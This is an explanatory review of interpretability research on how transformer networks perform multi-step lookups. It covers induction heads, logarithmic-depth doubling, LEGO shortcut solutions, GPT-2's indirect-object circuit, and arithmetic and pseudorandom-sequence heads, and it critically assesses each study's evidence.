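Doubling is possible in principle, and networks trained on a similar task behave as if they use it. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a task called k-hop induction heads, which repeats the lookup of an induction head k times. Each hop goes from a symbol to its previous occurrence and then one position to the right. In `baebcabebdea`, the first hop goes from the final `a` to the `b` after the previous `a`, and the second goes from that `b` to `c`.

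They state that a Transformer with one head per layer can make k hops in

```
⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers
```

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In their construction, the first layer copies every token one position to the right. The second layer matches the current token with these copies, which gives each position a pointer to the place one hop away. Every later layer follows the pointer and reads the pointer stored there, so the distance doubles.

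The formula gives five layers for twelve hops, but the construction appears to need six, because pointers span one hop after layer 2, two after layer 3, four after layer 4 and only eight after layer 5. The formula matches the construction when the number of hops, k, is a power of two. For other values, the logarithm should be rounded up. LEGO needs one layer fewer than the rounded-up formula gives because each clause names its parent, whereas the k-hop network uses its second layer to find the next position.

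Sanford and colleagues then trained networks of two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens, with up to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for up to 4 hops, five for up to 8, and six for up to 16. These results fit the count if the logarithm is rounded up. Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding one layer, but added more parameters.

The attention maps also resembled the construction. In a six-layer network on a 16-hop input, one head in layer 1 attended to the previous token. Selected heads in layers 2 to 6 attended to positions 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops away, while exact doubling would give 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8. A four-layer network got 61% of the 16-hop answers wrong, and its deeper heads matched no particular number of hops. The study did not test by intervention whether the answers depended on these heads.

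Much shallower solutions are unlikely. Sanford and colleagues prove that, if a standard conjecture about parallel computation is true, a network of limited width needs depth at least proportional to log k for large k.

### Combining operations before applying them

Li and colleagues used interventions to test the order of calculation. They trained language models to follow a list of 100 permutations and give the arrangement after each one. One version used the six permutations of three objects, which have the same structure as the triangle symmetries in LEGO Task 2. The other used the 120 permutations of five objects. Unlike LEGO clauses, the permutations come in the right order, so the task tests how a network combines operations without also testing how it finds them.

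The main model, Pythia-160M, has 12 layers, so it could not have applied 100 permutations one per layer. To find out what it did instead, the researchers used activation patching on pairs of inputs that differed only in the first permutation. At a chosen layer, they patched all the vectors up to position t.

If the model applied one permutation per layer, the effect of the first permutation would move one position further towards the end in each layer. If it combined neighbouring stretches, the effect would move about twice as far each time, and changing the answer would require replacing exponentially longer stretches. The researchers found this exponential pattern in some trained models. The accuracy of linear probes for the final arrangement also rose roughly exponentially with depth, as expected if the models combine stretches.

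Other models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even (its parity), then combined stretches to find the rest of the answer. The parity step resembles counting minus signs in LEGO. These models generally did worse on longer sequences. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the version without the parity step, and randomly initialised ones the version with it. GPT-2 models were split about evenly, whether or not they were pretrained.

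Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in any of the models. They caution that a model using a given algorithm must show that algorithm's patching and probing patterns, but that these patterns do not prove the model uses it. Pretraining may also have led BERT to a different solution on LEGO, but the Pythia results cannot establish this because the models and tasks differ.

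### Climbing a tree one level per layer

Other networks do take one step per layer, up to a point. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri et al., 2024) examines a six-layer network with one head per layer that finds paths in trees. The input lists the edges of a tree with 16 nodes, followed by a goal node and the root, and the network outputs the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

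The network works backwards from the goal. The head in layer 1 copies the upper node of every edge to the position of the lower node. A linear probe could read the complete edge from that position perfectly after layer 1, but hardly at all before it. The network also copies the goal to the final position. From layer 2 on, each head attends to the edge that leads down to the current node and copies that edge's upper node, so the network climbs one level per layer. This is close to the name-first schedule, with a local step followed by repeated matching.

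Brinkmann and colleagues tested the account with causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that should be interchangeable if a hypothesis is correct. They replaced the output of the head in layer ℓ with its output for another tree that had the same node ℓ−1 levels above the goal. If the head contributes only the identity of that node, the swap should not reduce performance. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept almost all of its performance. This is stronger evidence than a successful patch because it tests what information the head's output carries.

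In a six-layer network, one position can climb at most five steps. For longer paths, the network climbs from other nodes at the same time, using positions whose original content no longer matters, such as commas. It then joins the partial paths at the final position. When the researchers replaced the contents of these extra positions after layer 4, the predictions hardly changed for paths of up to five steps but changed substantially for longer ones. The network thus takes single steps and combines longer stretches, as a doubling network does.

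The network also used a simpler rule in its last two layers, raising the scores of the current node's children unless they were leaves. This let it make a reasonable guess when it could not trace the whole path. The detailed analysis covered only inputs that listed the edges from the leaves up to the root.

A transformer can also perform more steps by writing out the intermediate ones instead of adding layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies one-layer networks that do this on the same tree task.

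### Following a value through a program

The closest test to LEGO is in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* by Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025). They trained a 12-layer network on programs with 16 assignments, such as `b=8` and `q=b`, and a final query for one variable. The chain from the query to its number has one to four steps, and the other assignments are distractors. The programs have no operations to apply, and every variable is defined before another line uses it. The network answered more than 99.9% of the test programs correctly.

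To trace the value, the researchers changed the number at the root of the chain and patched vectors from the changed program into the original run. In the program `b=8`, `q=b`, `z=q`, the patches had an effect first at the `8`, then at the `b` in the second line, and then at the `q` in the third, so the value moved forwards from the root. It moved from the `8` to the `b` in layers 6 and 7, and from the `b` to the `q` in layers 7 and 8. Heads in layer 11 delivered the answer.

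One head in layer 8 handled both the second and third steps of the chain. So a head can do the same job for different variables, even in a network whose layers don't share weights.

The vectors at the right-hand symbols also fit the name-first schedule. Before layer 6, they contained both the number and the name of the variable on the left, in separate sets of directions. When Wu and colleagues swapped one set at a time between two programs, the answer changed as expected in 92% of cases for the numbers and 87% for the names. So the network joins a name to a value within the line, and later layers can use the name to find the value.

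On chains of four steps, however, patches stopped working after the second right-hand symbol, although the network still answered correctly. Wu and colleagues connect the weaker signals on long chains with the difficulty of tracking them. Another possible explanation is that the network combines links. If it has already linked the queried variable to one near the root, the number can skip the positions in between.

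The trained network also kept a shortcut it had learned early in training. Accuracy first jumped from 12% to 56%, when the network learned to answer with the number in the first or second line, and later jumped to 99%. Patching the trained network showed that a number in the first line often still went straight to the final position after layer 1. The order of resolution therefore depended on the input, even within one trained network.

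### Telling the schedules apart in LEGO

The hypothetical patching test for LEGO described earlier changes only the root value. It cannot directly reveal combined links, because c=−a is the same link whether `a` is 1 or −1. An extended version, also hypothetical, would change an operation in the middle of the chain as well.

Take the running example and two altered copies, one with `c=-b` instead of `c=+b` and one with `a=-1` instead of `a=+1`. Both changes flip the value of `d`. Now run the original sentence, but replace the vector at position 6, where `d` is defined, with the vector from an altered copy. Repeat this after every layer and note the first layer at which the patch flips the answer for `d`:

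| Altered clause | Alternating | Name-first | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| `c=-b` | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| `a=-1` | 7 | 4 | 3 |

In the alternating and name-first schedules, `d` receives only the finished value of `c`, so both changes arrive together. In a doubling network, the operation in the clause for `c` arrives first, as part of the link from `d` to `b`. A trained network might start several layers late, as the one in the variable-binding study did, but that would delay both rows of the table without changing the gap between them.

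## When does a network reach the answer without following the chain?

On Task 1, a network can work out the last variable in the chain without resolving any of the others. Every minus sign flips the value, so a variable's value depends only on whether the number of minus signs from the root up to that variable is even or odd. For a variable in the middle of the chain, the network must follow the chain to find which minus signs come before it, because the clauses are in random order. For the last variable, every minus sign in the sentence counts, so the network doesn't need to know their order.

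The last variable is also easy to recognise because it is the only one that appears once. In the running example, `b=-a; d=-c; c=+b; a=+1;`, the letters `a`, `b` and `c` each appear twice and `d` appears once. The sentence has two minus signs, an even number, so `d=1`. Zhang and colleagues call this method a shortcut solution, and their learning curves suggest that networks trained from random weights learn it before they learn to follow the chain.

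### How a network could count minus signs

In principle, one attention layer and one feed-forward layer are enough to compute the answer without following the chain. If a head at `d` gives equal weight to all 22 positions, 2/22 of its output comes from minus signs, and the feed-forward layer only has to convert this fraction into a value. In a twelve-clause sentence, the number of minus signs can range from 0 to 12. Each extra one raises the fraction by only 1/62 but reverses the answer, so the feed-forward layer has to learn a function that alternates between the two answers across 13 closely spaced inputs. A head that attended only to minus signs would lose the count, because its weights would sum to 1 whether there were two minus signs or ten.

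An association head copies an average over the whole sentence when a symbol has no match. Among the variables, only the last has no match, so a single head could both recognise it and supply the count through that average. The definitions permit this, but Zhang and colleagues did not look for such a head.

A network that has the last value can also work backwards. In the running example, d=1 and `d=-c` give c=−1, and the other end of the chain gives a=1 and b=−1. In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues write that networks that fail to extrapolate seem to work from both ends. That could explain how twelve layers resolve twelve variables. At one transfer per layer, following the chain from the root takes 23 layers. If the first layer also supplies the last variable's value, working from both ends takes 11, because each end covers only six variables.

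### Inputs that break the shortcut

Zhang and colleagues list four kinds of input on which counting fails but following the chain still works. The table applies each to the running example.

| Change to the running example | Minus signs | Variables that appear once | Correct value | Value from counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | `d` | 1 | 1 |
| Repeat the clause `b=-a` | 3 | `d` | 1 | −1 |
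| Add the redundant clause `c=-a` | 3 | `d` | 1 | −1 |
| Replace `c=+b` with `c=+a` (two branches) | 2 | `b` and `d` | −1 for both | 1 for both |
| Replace `c=+b` with `c=+1` (two chains) | 2 | `b` and `d` | −1 for both | 1 for both |

The paper does not report how trained networks perform on such inputs. The results would need careful interpretation, because none of these inputs can occur in training and even a network that follows the chain might fail on them. For example, repeating `b=-a` gives `b` a third occurrence, so an association head would have to split its attention weight.

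Counting does not solve Task 2 either, because the order of operations matters for the symmetries of a triangle. The number of reflections determines only whether the last value is a reflection, which narrows six possible values to three. Li and colleagues describe a way to find the exact value in a fixed number of layers, by tracking whether the number of reflections is odd or even and counting rotations modulo 3. This method requires the order of the operations, because a reflection reverses the direction of the rotations on one side of it. Li and colleagues' sequences list the operations in order, but LEGO shuffles its clauses.

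### What the learning curves show

When Zhang and colleagues supervised all twelve variables in BERT and ALBERT, accuracy on the last variable, #11, rose earlier than accuracy on almost all the others. Accuracy also fell on a variable the network had already learned, #2 in ALBERT and #3 in BERT. Later, accuracy on #11 dropped too, then recovered along with the rest. Zhang and colleagues infer that the networks learned the shortcut first, then replaced it with a solution that works for every variable. This inference does not fit well with their introduction, which suggests that some trained networks still jump to the end of the chain.

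A network that predicts #11 correctly while still failing on #10 has probably not gone through #10. The curves are therefore fairly good evidence that the network does not follow the chain at that stage, but they do not show what it does instead. Changing any one sign flips the value of #11, so every correct method must give the same answer as counting the minus signs. The network could count them all in one layer or combine them in stages with the same accuracy.

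Zhang and colleagues write only that the networks do this "perhaps by counting". They show no attention map of a counting head and report no ablation or patching of one. Such a head would be easy to miss because its nearly uniform attention would match neither the association nor the manipulation template.

To test whether the shortcut does harm, Zhang and colleagues trained some networks on variables #0 to #4 and others on those plus #11. Despite the extra labels, the second group extrapolated worse, to #5 in BERT and to #6 in ALBERT. The researchers conclude that the shortcut impedes extrapolation. Supervising #8 instead of #11 would have been a useful control. Variable #8 is also far beyond the first five, but it appears twice, so the network could not recognise it as easily or get its value from the total count.

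When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained BERT and ALBERT on all twelve variables, #11 did not show the early rise and improved at the same time as the others or after them. The curves for mimicked networks looked similar. The researchers suggest that speed may be the reason, since pretrained BERT had learned the whole chain by the epoch at which randomly initialised BERT had learned the shortcut. If so, the two attention patterns make it easier to learn the chain first but do not block the shortcut.

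Zhang and colleagues add that pretrained BERT may extrapolate better partly because it avoids the shortcut. This cannot explain the result in the standard experiment, which supervises only #0 to #5. As they point out, a network cannot learn the shortcut if it never receives answers for #11. Randomly initialised BERT must extrapolate poorly in that experiment for some other reason.

### Why shallow solutions exist

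Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, explain why Transformers can often avoid working step by step. They study semiautomata, which have a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input:

```
q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)
```

The parity counter is a simple example. Its state is a single bit, and each input either flips the bit or leaves it alone, as `-` and `+` do in Task 1.

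A network that applies one input per layer needs T layers for T inputs. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than T. In this sense a shortcut can be completely correct, and the doubling schedule from the previous section is one. They prove the following:

| Semiautomaton | Depth needed for T inputs |
|---|---|
| Any | proportional to log T is enough |
| Solvable | a constant that does not depend on T is enough |
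| Parity counter | one layer is enough |
| Non-solvable | no constant is enough, if a standard conjecture holds |

The logarithmic solution works by doubling. Roughly, a semiautomaton is solvable if its operations do not contain a group as complicated as all the permutations of five objects. Solvable semiautomata break down into simple memory units and counters that wrap around, such as one that tracks odd or even. One Transformer layer can simulate each part. The operations of both LEGO tasks form solvable groups, but the theorem assumes that the inputs arrive in order. In LEGO, it therefore applies directly only where order does not matter, as with the last variable in Task 1.

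Training often finds such solutions. Liu and colleagues trained networks of 1 to 16 layers on sequences of 100 inputs from 19 semiautomata. For every semiautomaton, the best network from 20 runs got more than 99% of answers right on new sequences of the same kind, though training was unstable. In some networks, the researchers found heads with uniform attention, which a summing step requires, but they did not work out the full mechanism.

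The learned solutions failed on unfamiliar inputs. In parity training, each input flipped the bit with probability 1/2, and accuracy fell when testing used a different probability. This may be because a training sequence of 100 inputs usually has close to 50 flips, and only about one in 13,000 has 30 or fewer or 70 or more. A feed-forward layer that had memorised which counts are odd would have no training examples with 85 flips. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. An LSTM, which updates its state one input at a time, had perfect accuracy in both tests, as did a Transformer that wrote out the intermediate states and gave more weight to recent positions.

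A shortcut that would be correct if fully learned can therefore become unreliable, because the training data may not cover every value of the quantity it depends on, here the count. In LEGO this problem is small. A sentence with twelve clauses has only 13 possible counts, and even the rarest, 0 and 12, should each appear in about 29 of the 120,000 training sentences. Extra clauses or branches are more likely than an unusual count to make the minus-sign shortcut fail.

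### Heads that track parity

The networks that Li and colleagues trained to combine permutations provide the direct evidence that the LEGO study lacks. They found parity heads, which attend to permutations made up of an odd number of swaps, in the early layers of the networks that start with parity, but found none in the networks that skip the parity step.

The other tests support this account. A linear probe could read the parity of the final arrangement from early or middle layers of the networks with parity heads, but only from the last layer, or not at all, in the other networks. Patching intermediate layers of a network that had the parity step also produced the expected errors, in which the predicted arrangement had the wrong parity.

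The networks' learning curves resemble those for LEGO. Networks with a parity step learned parity first, over the full length of the training sequences, and only then learned the complete arrangement. The others improved on both at the same time. But the networks with a parity step kept it as part of the final solution, whereas Zhang and colleagues think their LEGO networks gave up the shortcut.

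Li and colleagues could also influence which solution a network learned. Networks first trained to predict only parity went on to learn the version with the parity step, even pretrained Pythia models, which normally learn the version without it. Randomly initialised networks always learned the version without the parity step if they were first trained on sequences with uneven, topic-like frequencies of permutations. Training them first on uniformly random sequences made no difference, so extra training alone does not explain the effect. Pretraining might likewise make BERT less likely to solve LEGO by counting, but nobody has tested this with parity probes.

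### Learning related tasks in sequence

Redman and colleagues looked for shortcuts in BERT and ALBERT by training them on three related versions of LEGO, one after another. Each version uses two of the six triangle symmetries as values and two as operations. One operation swaps the two values and the other leaves them unchanged, so each version has the same structure as Task 1 but different symbols. The researchers trained the networks for 100 epochs on each version with chains of four variables, tested them on chains of six, and repeated the experiments with four random seeds.

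With 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, BERT and ALBERT both reached 100% accuracy on the fourth variable in the first version. ALBERT extrapolated to the fifth and sixth, while BERT stayed near chance (50%). ALBERT then learned the second and third versions faster and extrapolated better on each. BERT benefited less from its earlier training, and one of its four runs failed to learn the fourth variable in the new versions.

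After each switch, accuracy on the earlier versions fell to almost zero in both architectures, far below the 50% expected from guessing between the two correct values. The three versions use different pairs of values, so a network that always answers from the current pair gets every earlier example wrong, even if it can still follow a chain. Near-zero accuracy therefore does not necessarily mean that the network has forgotten everything. Mixing in 1% of the old training data prevented nearly all of this drop in smaller networks, which suggests that much of what they had learned was still usable.

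Redman and colleagues also varied the number of layers. ALBERT needed at least four layers to learn the fourth variable and at least six to predict the fifth almost perfectly. This roughly fits a schedule that resolves one variable per layer. BERT learned the fourth variable quite well with only two layers if it had enough heads, although even the doubling schedule would need three. This gives a reason to suspect that BERT uses a shortcut, even without evidence from attention maps.

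Redman and colleagues averaged attention maps over 50 inputs for each of four runs of the smaller networks, which had six layers with one head each. In ALBERT, the tokens of a clause attended mainly to the preceding clause, especially in the later layers. This pattern strengthened after training on the second version. They interpret it as a loop that uses the previous result to find the next one. In BERT, the pattern was weaker and faded in later layers, where tokens throughout the sentence instead attended to the same token in the first clause. They interpret this attention to one token as a shortcut, which persisted in a slightly weaker form after training on the second version.

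The maps do not show what the shortcut computes. It probably does not count swaps over the whole sentence, because the fourth variable is not the last in a chain of six, so the total count would give its value correctly only half the time. The single token could be where the network has collected useful information, or where the head attends when it has nothing to copy. ALBERT's pattern is also ambiguous if the displayed clauses were in chain order, because attending at a fixed offset would then produce the same pattern. Redman and colleagues did not test causation, and they write that further work is needed to show that ALBERT's attention patterns carry out a loop.

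In a final experiment, the three versions shared one value, and the test sentences mixed all of them. ALBERT predicted the fifth variable with about 35% accuracy after training on the versions in sequence, and nearly 60% when the researchers mixed in old examples. Training on the full mixture from the start gave 85%. A curriculum that gradually combined the versions brought ALBERT, but not BERT, close to that level. The researchers conclude that early training had entrenched BERT's shortcut. The result is consistent with this, but they did not remove the suspected shortcut to see whether BERT then learned the mixture.

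### How varied training data discourages a positional shortcut

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, prove when training favours matching symbols over memorising positions. In their task, a trigger token appears twice in a sequence, and the network has to repeat the token that followed its first appearance. The training sequences have ℓ irrelevant tokens before the first trigger and another ℓ between the answer and the second trigger. If ℓ is 3, the answer is always at position 5 and the second trigger at position 9.

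When every training sequence has the answer at position 5 and the second trigger at position 9, a network can reach perfect training accuracy in two ways. It can match the two triggers and copy the token after the first, as an induction head does, or it can learn to copy from position 5 to position 9. A test sequence with one irrelevant token before the first trigger and five after the answer distinguishes the two methods. The second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is at position 3, so the positional rule copies the wrong token.

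The outcome depends on how much ℓ varies in training. If q_ℓ is the probability of length ℓ, Kawata and colleagues define the ratio

```
R = max_ℓ (q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ / ℓ)
```

There are provably two thresholds for R, both of order 1/N, where N is the number of different trigger tokens. Below the lower threshold, the trained network answers correctly wherever the first trigger appears, up to the maximum sequence length. Above the upper one, it fails on some of these sequences.

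The ratio compares the strengths of the two solutions after a training step. Each length strengthens a different link between positions, such as from position 9 to position 5, by an amount roughly proportional to q_ℓ/ℓ. All lengths strengthen the same link between matching triggers, so their contributions add up. With several triggers, the matching signal is divided among them, so more triggers require more varied lengths.

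If every sequence has ℓ=3, R is 1. If ℓ is equally likely to be any number from 3 to 8, R falls to 0.27. Kawata and colleagues found that, with two triggers, the link from position 9 to position 5 dominated the weights in the first case and trigger matching dominated in the second. Longer sequences also help, with R falling to 0.19 for an equally wide range of ℓ, from 20 to 25. But the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the length, so there is a trade-off between generalisation and computing time.

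The proof covers a one-layer network that takes one large training step on each of its two weight matrices. It also assumes that every position is given the identity of the previous token, which would normally require an earlier layer. A three-layer network with ordinary training showed the same trend, though the transition was less sharp. As the lengths became more varied, the network became more accurate on the altered test sequences and made fewer errors from copying the old position.

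In LEGO, shuffling the clauses makes a fixed offset unreliable, but it doesn't discourage counting minus signs, because their number is the same in any order. To make counting unreliable, the training sentences would have to include something like the repeated clauses or separate chains in the table above.

Wu and colleagues' programs contain irrelevant assignments but still allowed the first-line shortcut described earlier, because their generator favoured long chains, whose numbers tend to appear in the first lines. While the network relied on this shortcut, it solved more than 90% of programs with the answer in the first line and about 65% of those with the answer in the second. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network's later ability to follow a chain overrides the shortcut only when necessary.

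## Do the same two roles appear in other tasks and in language models?

Language models also combine a local step with a matching step. Elhage and colleagues found this combination in 2021, before the LEGO study, in small Transformers that read text from left to right and had only attention layers. They named the matching part the induction head.

### How an induction head continues a repeated pattern

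An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. If a text contains A B and later another A, the head makes B more likely as the next token. It depends on another head in an earlier layer. In the sequence `A B C D A`, with positions numbered from 1, the two work as follows:

1. In layer 1, a previous-token head attends one position back from every position. Position 2 now holds its own token, B, and a copied label, A.
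2. In layer 2, position 5 holds A as its own token. The induction head compares this A with the copied labels and attends to position 2.
3. The induction head copies B from position 2 to position 5, which raises the score for B as the next token.

The previous-token head is a manipulation head with a very narrow band. The induction head matches symbols at any distance, as an association head does, but it compares a token with a label. If V is the previous-token head's output-value product and M is the induction head's query-key product, the label at position 2 is e_A V, and its part of the score is

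```
e_A M (e_A V)ᵀ  =  e_A (M Vᵀ) e_Aᵀ
```

In an association head, M must act like the identity matrix on token embeddings. In an induction head, M Vᵀ must do so, and M alone may look nothing like the identity. The attention maps also differ: position 5 in the induction head attends to B, which the association template does not count as a match.

The local step has to come first in a left-to-right model. An association head at position 5 could attend to the A at position 1, but position 1 has no information about B, which comes later. In BERT, a local head could first move B one position to the left, and an ordinary association head could then copy it from position 1. The name-first schedule for LEGO has the same order as an induction head, since it labels the variables before matching them.

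Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. They describe a one-layer model as a collection of bigrams and "skip-trigrams", in which an earlier token A changes the chance that C follows B. Each of these patterns applies only to particular tokens, whereas an induction head applies one rule to any pair of tokens, including pairs absent from training.

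Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for the same heads in larger models. Because weights are harder to analyse in these models, the researchers defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help. They followed 34 models through training and ran more than 50,000 head ablations.

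In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. During the same period, the models acquired most of their ability to use context, which the researchers measured by comparing the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement in context use shifted to match. They consider the evidence that induction heads provide most of this ability to be strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only correlational for large models.

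### Were Zhang and colleagues the first?

Zhang and colleagues published the LEGO paper in June 2022, six months after Elhage and colleagues published theirs and three months after Olsson and colleagues. They say that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to show that attention to identical tokens matters, but they cite neither earlier paper. They don't claim to be the first to show that local patterns matter, and they cite several earlier studies of those patterns.

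Taken literally, the claim is compatible with the work on induction heads, because an induction head attends to the token after the match, not to the matching token itself. But its query-key part compares token identities at any distance, and Olsson and colleagues had already used ablations to test whether such heads matter. Earlier work had therefore shown that matching identical tokens is useful, although Zhang and colleagues may have been the first to show this for the association map.

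### Duplicate-token heads in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, November 2022) described heads in the smallest GPT-2 that do attend directly to an identical token. Each sentence in the study names two people and then repeats one of the names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". On 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 scored the right name above the repeated one in 99.3% of cases, by 3.56 points on average.

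The researchers used path patching to work back from the answer, and arrived at a circuit of 26 heads. Its main route has three steps:

1. Two duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first.
2. Four heads in later layers carry the result to the end of the sentence.
3. Three name-mover heads attend from the end of the sentence to the names and copy one. The result from step 2 steers them away from "John", so they copy "Mary".

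A parallel route uses induction heads. Previous-token heads copy the first "John" to the word after it, and two induction heads attend to that word from the second "John".

The duplicate-token heads have the attention map of an association head, but they seem to copy the position of the first "John" rather than a value, and later heads use that position as a pointer. To test this, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads from sentences with altered position information. The right name's lead fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the four later heads. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different name at the same positions caused less than 8% of that drop.

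On random tokens, the duplicate-token heads attended strongly to earlier occurrences of the same token. The researchers did not have time to check the weights to confirm that these heads compare token identities and copy position vectors. The induction heads also passed the usual tests on random tokens, but in this circuit they provide position information instead of predicting the next token.

If GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence with a second "Mary", and the share of sentences in which "John" scored higher than "Mary" rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When they added an extra "John" instead, the share fell to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

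The name-mover heads fit neither role. They attend from "to" to "Mary", which is a different token and may not be nearby. Two other heads attend to names and lower those names' scores. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name-mover heads, the correct name's lead fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. Of the eight strongest replacements, only four had closely resembled name-mover heads before the removal.

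A much smaller network can solve this task if it is trained on nothing else. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reduced the sentences to three names and a marker, so that "John Mary Mary" should produce "John". A one-layer model with two attention heads and no feed-forward network solved all 60 possible sequences. A model with one head learned only that the answer was one of the two names, and gave each a probability of about 50%.

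In the two-head network, one head attends about equally to the first two names, mainly by position. The other appears to attend to the third name and to whichever of the first two differs from it. This pattern can hold only on average over many pairs of names, because a head in the first layer scores each position separately. When the first two names and their order are fixed, the third name cannot change the ratio between the weights on them. The pattern therefore does not show that the head detects the duplicate in individual sequences.

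Adhikari also trained a network with two layers of one head each. Subtracting the first layer's output from the input to the second layer's queries reduced accuracy by about 100%, compared with 93% for the values and 27% for the keys. An induction head receives the previous token's identity through its keys, so this network relies mainly on a different connection between the layers.

### Assigning variables and adding them

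Among the algorithmic tasks, the one in *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) is the closest match to LEGO. The network receives assignments followed by a sum, such as `c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19=?`, and should answer 36. Sums wrap around at 59. The network has two layers with one head each and reads from left to right. Random padding between the assignments makes absolute positions unreliable.

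In layer 1, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it, so the position of `17` receives the label `b`. The final equals sign attends to the two terms of the sum and receives `b` and `19`. In layer 2, the equals sign uses the label `b` to find `17`, and the feed-forward network adds the two numbers.

The matching step compares two labels, both of which have passed through the layer 1 head. Exoo and colleagues calculated the scores for all pairs of labels directly from the weights:

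```
(E V) M (E V)ᵀ
```

E contains the variables' embeddings, V is the layer 1 head's output-value product, and M is the layer 2 head's query-key product. The result had a strong diagonal, so each label matched itself. Neither the LEGO study nor the GPT-2 study analyzed the weights of its matching heads in this way.

The layer 1 head both labels the assigned numbers and collects the terms of the sum. Its attention to the previous token depends on token type as well as position. Each number's attention scores are higher for all variables than for other tokens, and the position vectors then favour the variable immediately before the number.

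The network learned to add before it learned to look up variables. Between training steps 5,300 and 5,400, the diagonal became strong and accuracy on sums with variables jumped. The rule now worked for most symbols, but the network still failed when `b` appeared in a position in the sum where it never appeared in training. The equals sign did not attend strongly enough to `b` there until between about steps 14,500 and 16,000. The network eventually reached 99.6% accuracy on a test set of such unseen arrangements.

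Exoo and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, why training produces label matching. They start from a network that can already add and whose first layer already labels the numbers. The largest term in the next update to the layer 2 query-key weights is then

```
Σ_v ℓ_v (ℓ_v + p_T)ᵀ
```

where ℓ_v is the label for variable v and p_T is the position vector of the equals sign. The product of ℓ_v with itself makes identical labels match. The product with p_T makes the equals sign attend to any labelled number, whatever its label. Each sequence in the proof contains only one assignment, so this second effect does no harm there, and the proof does not analyse how training handles several competing assignments.

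To test addition separately, the researchers passed pairs of numbers directly to the later part of the circuit. It gave the right sum for all but two of the 3,481 pairs (99.94%). This confirms the feed-forward network's role in addition. The evidence for matching comes from the weights, the attention maps and linear probes.

A network that writes out its intermediate results can use attention to repeat a step. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) observed a specialised attention mechanism that does this in chain-of-thought tasks, and called it an iteration head. They tracked how it emerged during training and measured how well the resulting skill transferred to other tasks. Exoo and colleagues relate this work to research on induction heads.

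### Attention by position over longer distances

Multiplication requires picking out digits by their place in the number, regardless of their values. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer Transformers to multiply a five-digit number by a single digit. With three heads, accuracy was 89.8% when the network wrote the answer in the usual order and 99.8% when it wrote the digits in reverse. In reverse order, the network can use the digits it has already written to work out carries.

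They then removed each head of the reverse-order network by mean ablation and measured the loss on examples that required different subtasks:

| Removed head | Multiplying two digits | Carrying | Carrying across several digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Head 0 | 0.315 | 7.846 | 0.784 |
| Head 1 | 0.632 | 0.979 | 6.161 |
| Head 2 | 5.552 | 1.258 | 1.116 |

Removing each head mainly affects one subtask, and Qiu and colleagues conclude that each head has a well-defined role. But they call a loss of 1.258 a minor impact, although it means the right digit typically gets a probability of only 28%. The large losses are also well above 2.30, the loss from guessing evenly among ten digits, so the ablated network strongly favors wrong digits.

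The researchers chose three heads partly because the attention maps separated the subtasks most clearly at that number. With fewer heads, one head appeared to do several subtasks, and with more, several heads appeared to do the same subtask. Having one head per subtask is therefore partly a result of that choice. The researchers compared networks with different numbers of heads by their attention maps and overall accuracy, since the reported ablations cover only the three-head network.

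These heads attend by position, but not in the fixed local band of a manipulation head. In the usual order, the matching digit of the five-digit number is always eight positions back from where the network predicts the answer digit. In reverse order, the distance grows from 3 to 11 in steps of two, because each prediction is one position further right and its matching digit is one position further left. A band with a fixed offset therefore could not track the matching digits.

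Long-distance attention by position also appears in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025). Tao and Barkeshli trained Transformers to continue sequences from a widely used family of random number generators. Each generator updates a hidden number by a fixed formula and outputs a scrambled part of it. With a 16-bit hidden number, a four-layer network trained on one type of generator predicted the next output almost perfectly after seeing 128 outputs, even for generator settings not used in training.

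Tao and Barkeshli examined attention distances in a network trained on several types of generator together. In its first layer, attention peaked at distances of 64, 128 and 256. These distances make sense because the kth lowest bit of the hidden number repeats every 2^k steps, so the hidden number 64 steps back has the same six lowest bits. In later layers, attention shifted to shorter distances. The first layer's attention was therefore long-range but determined by position, a combination that the definitions of association and manipulation don't cover.

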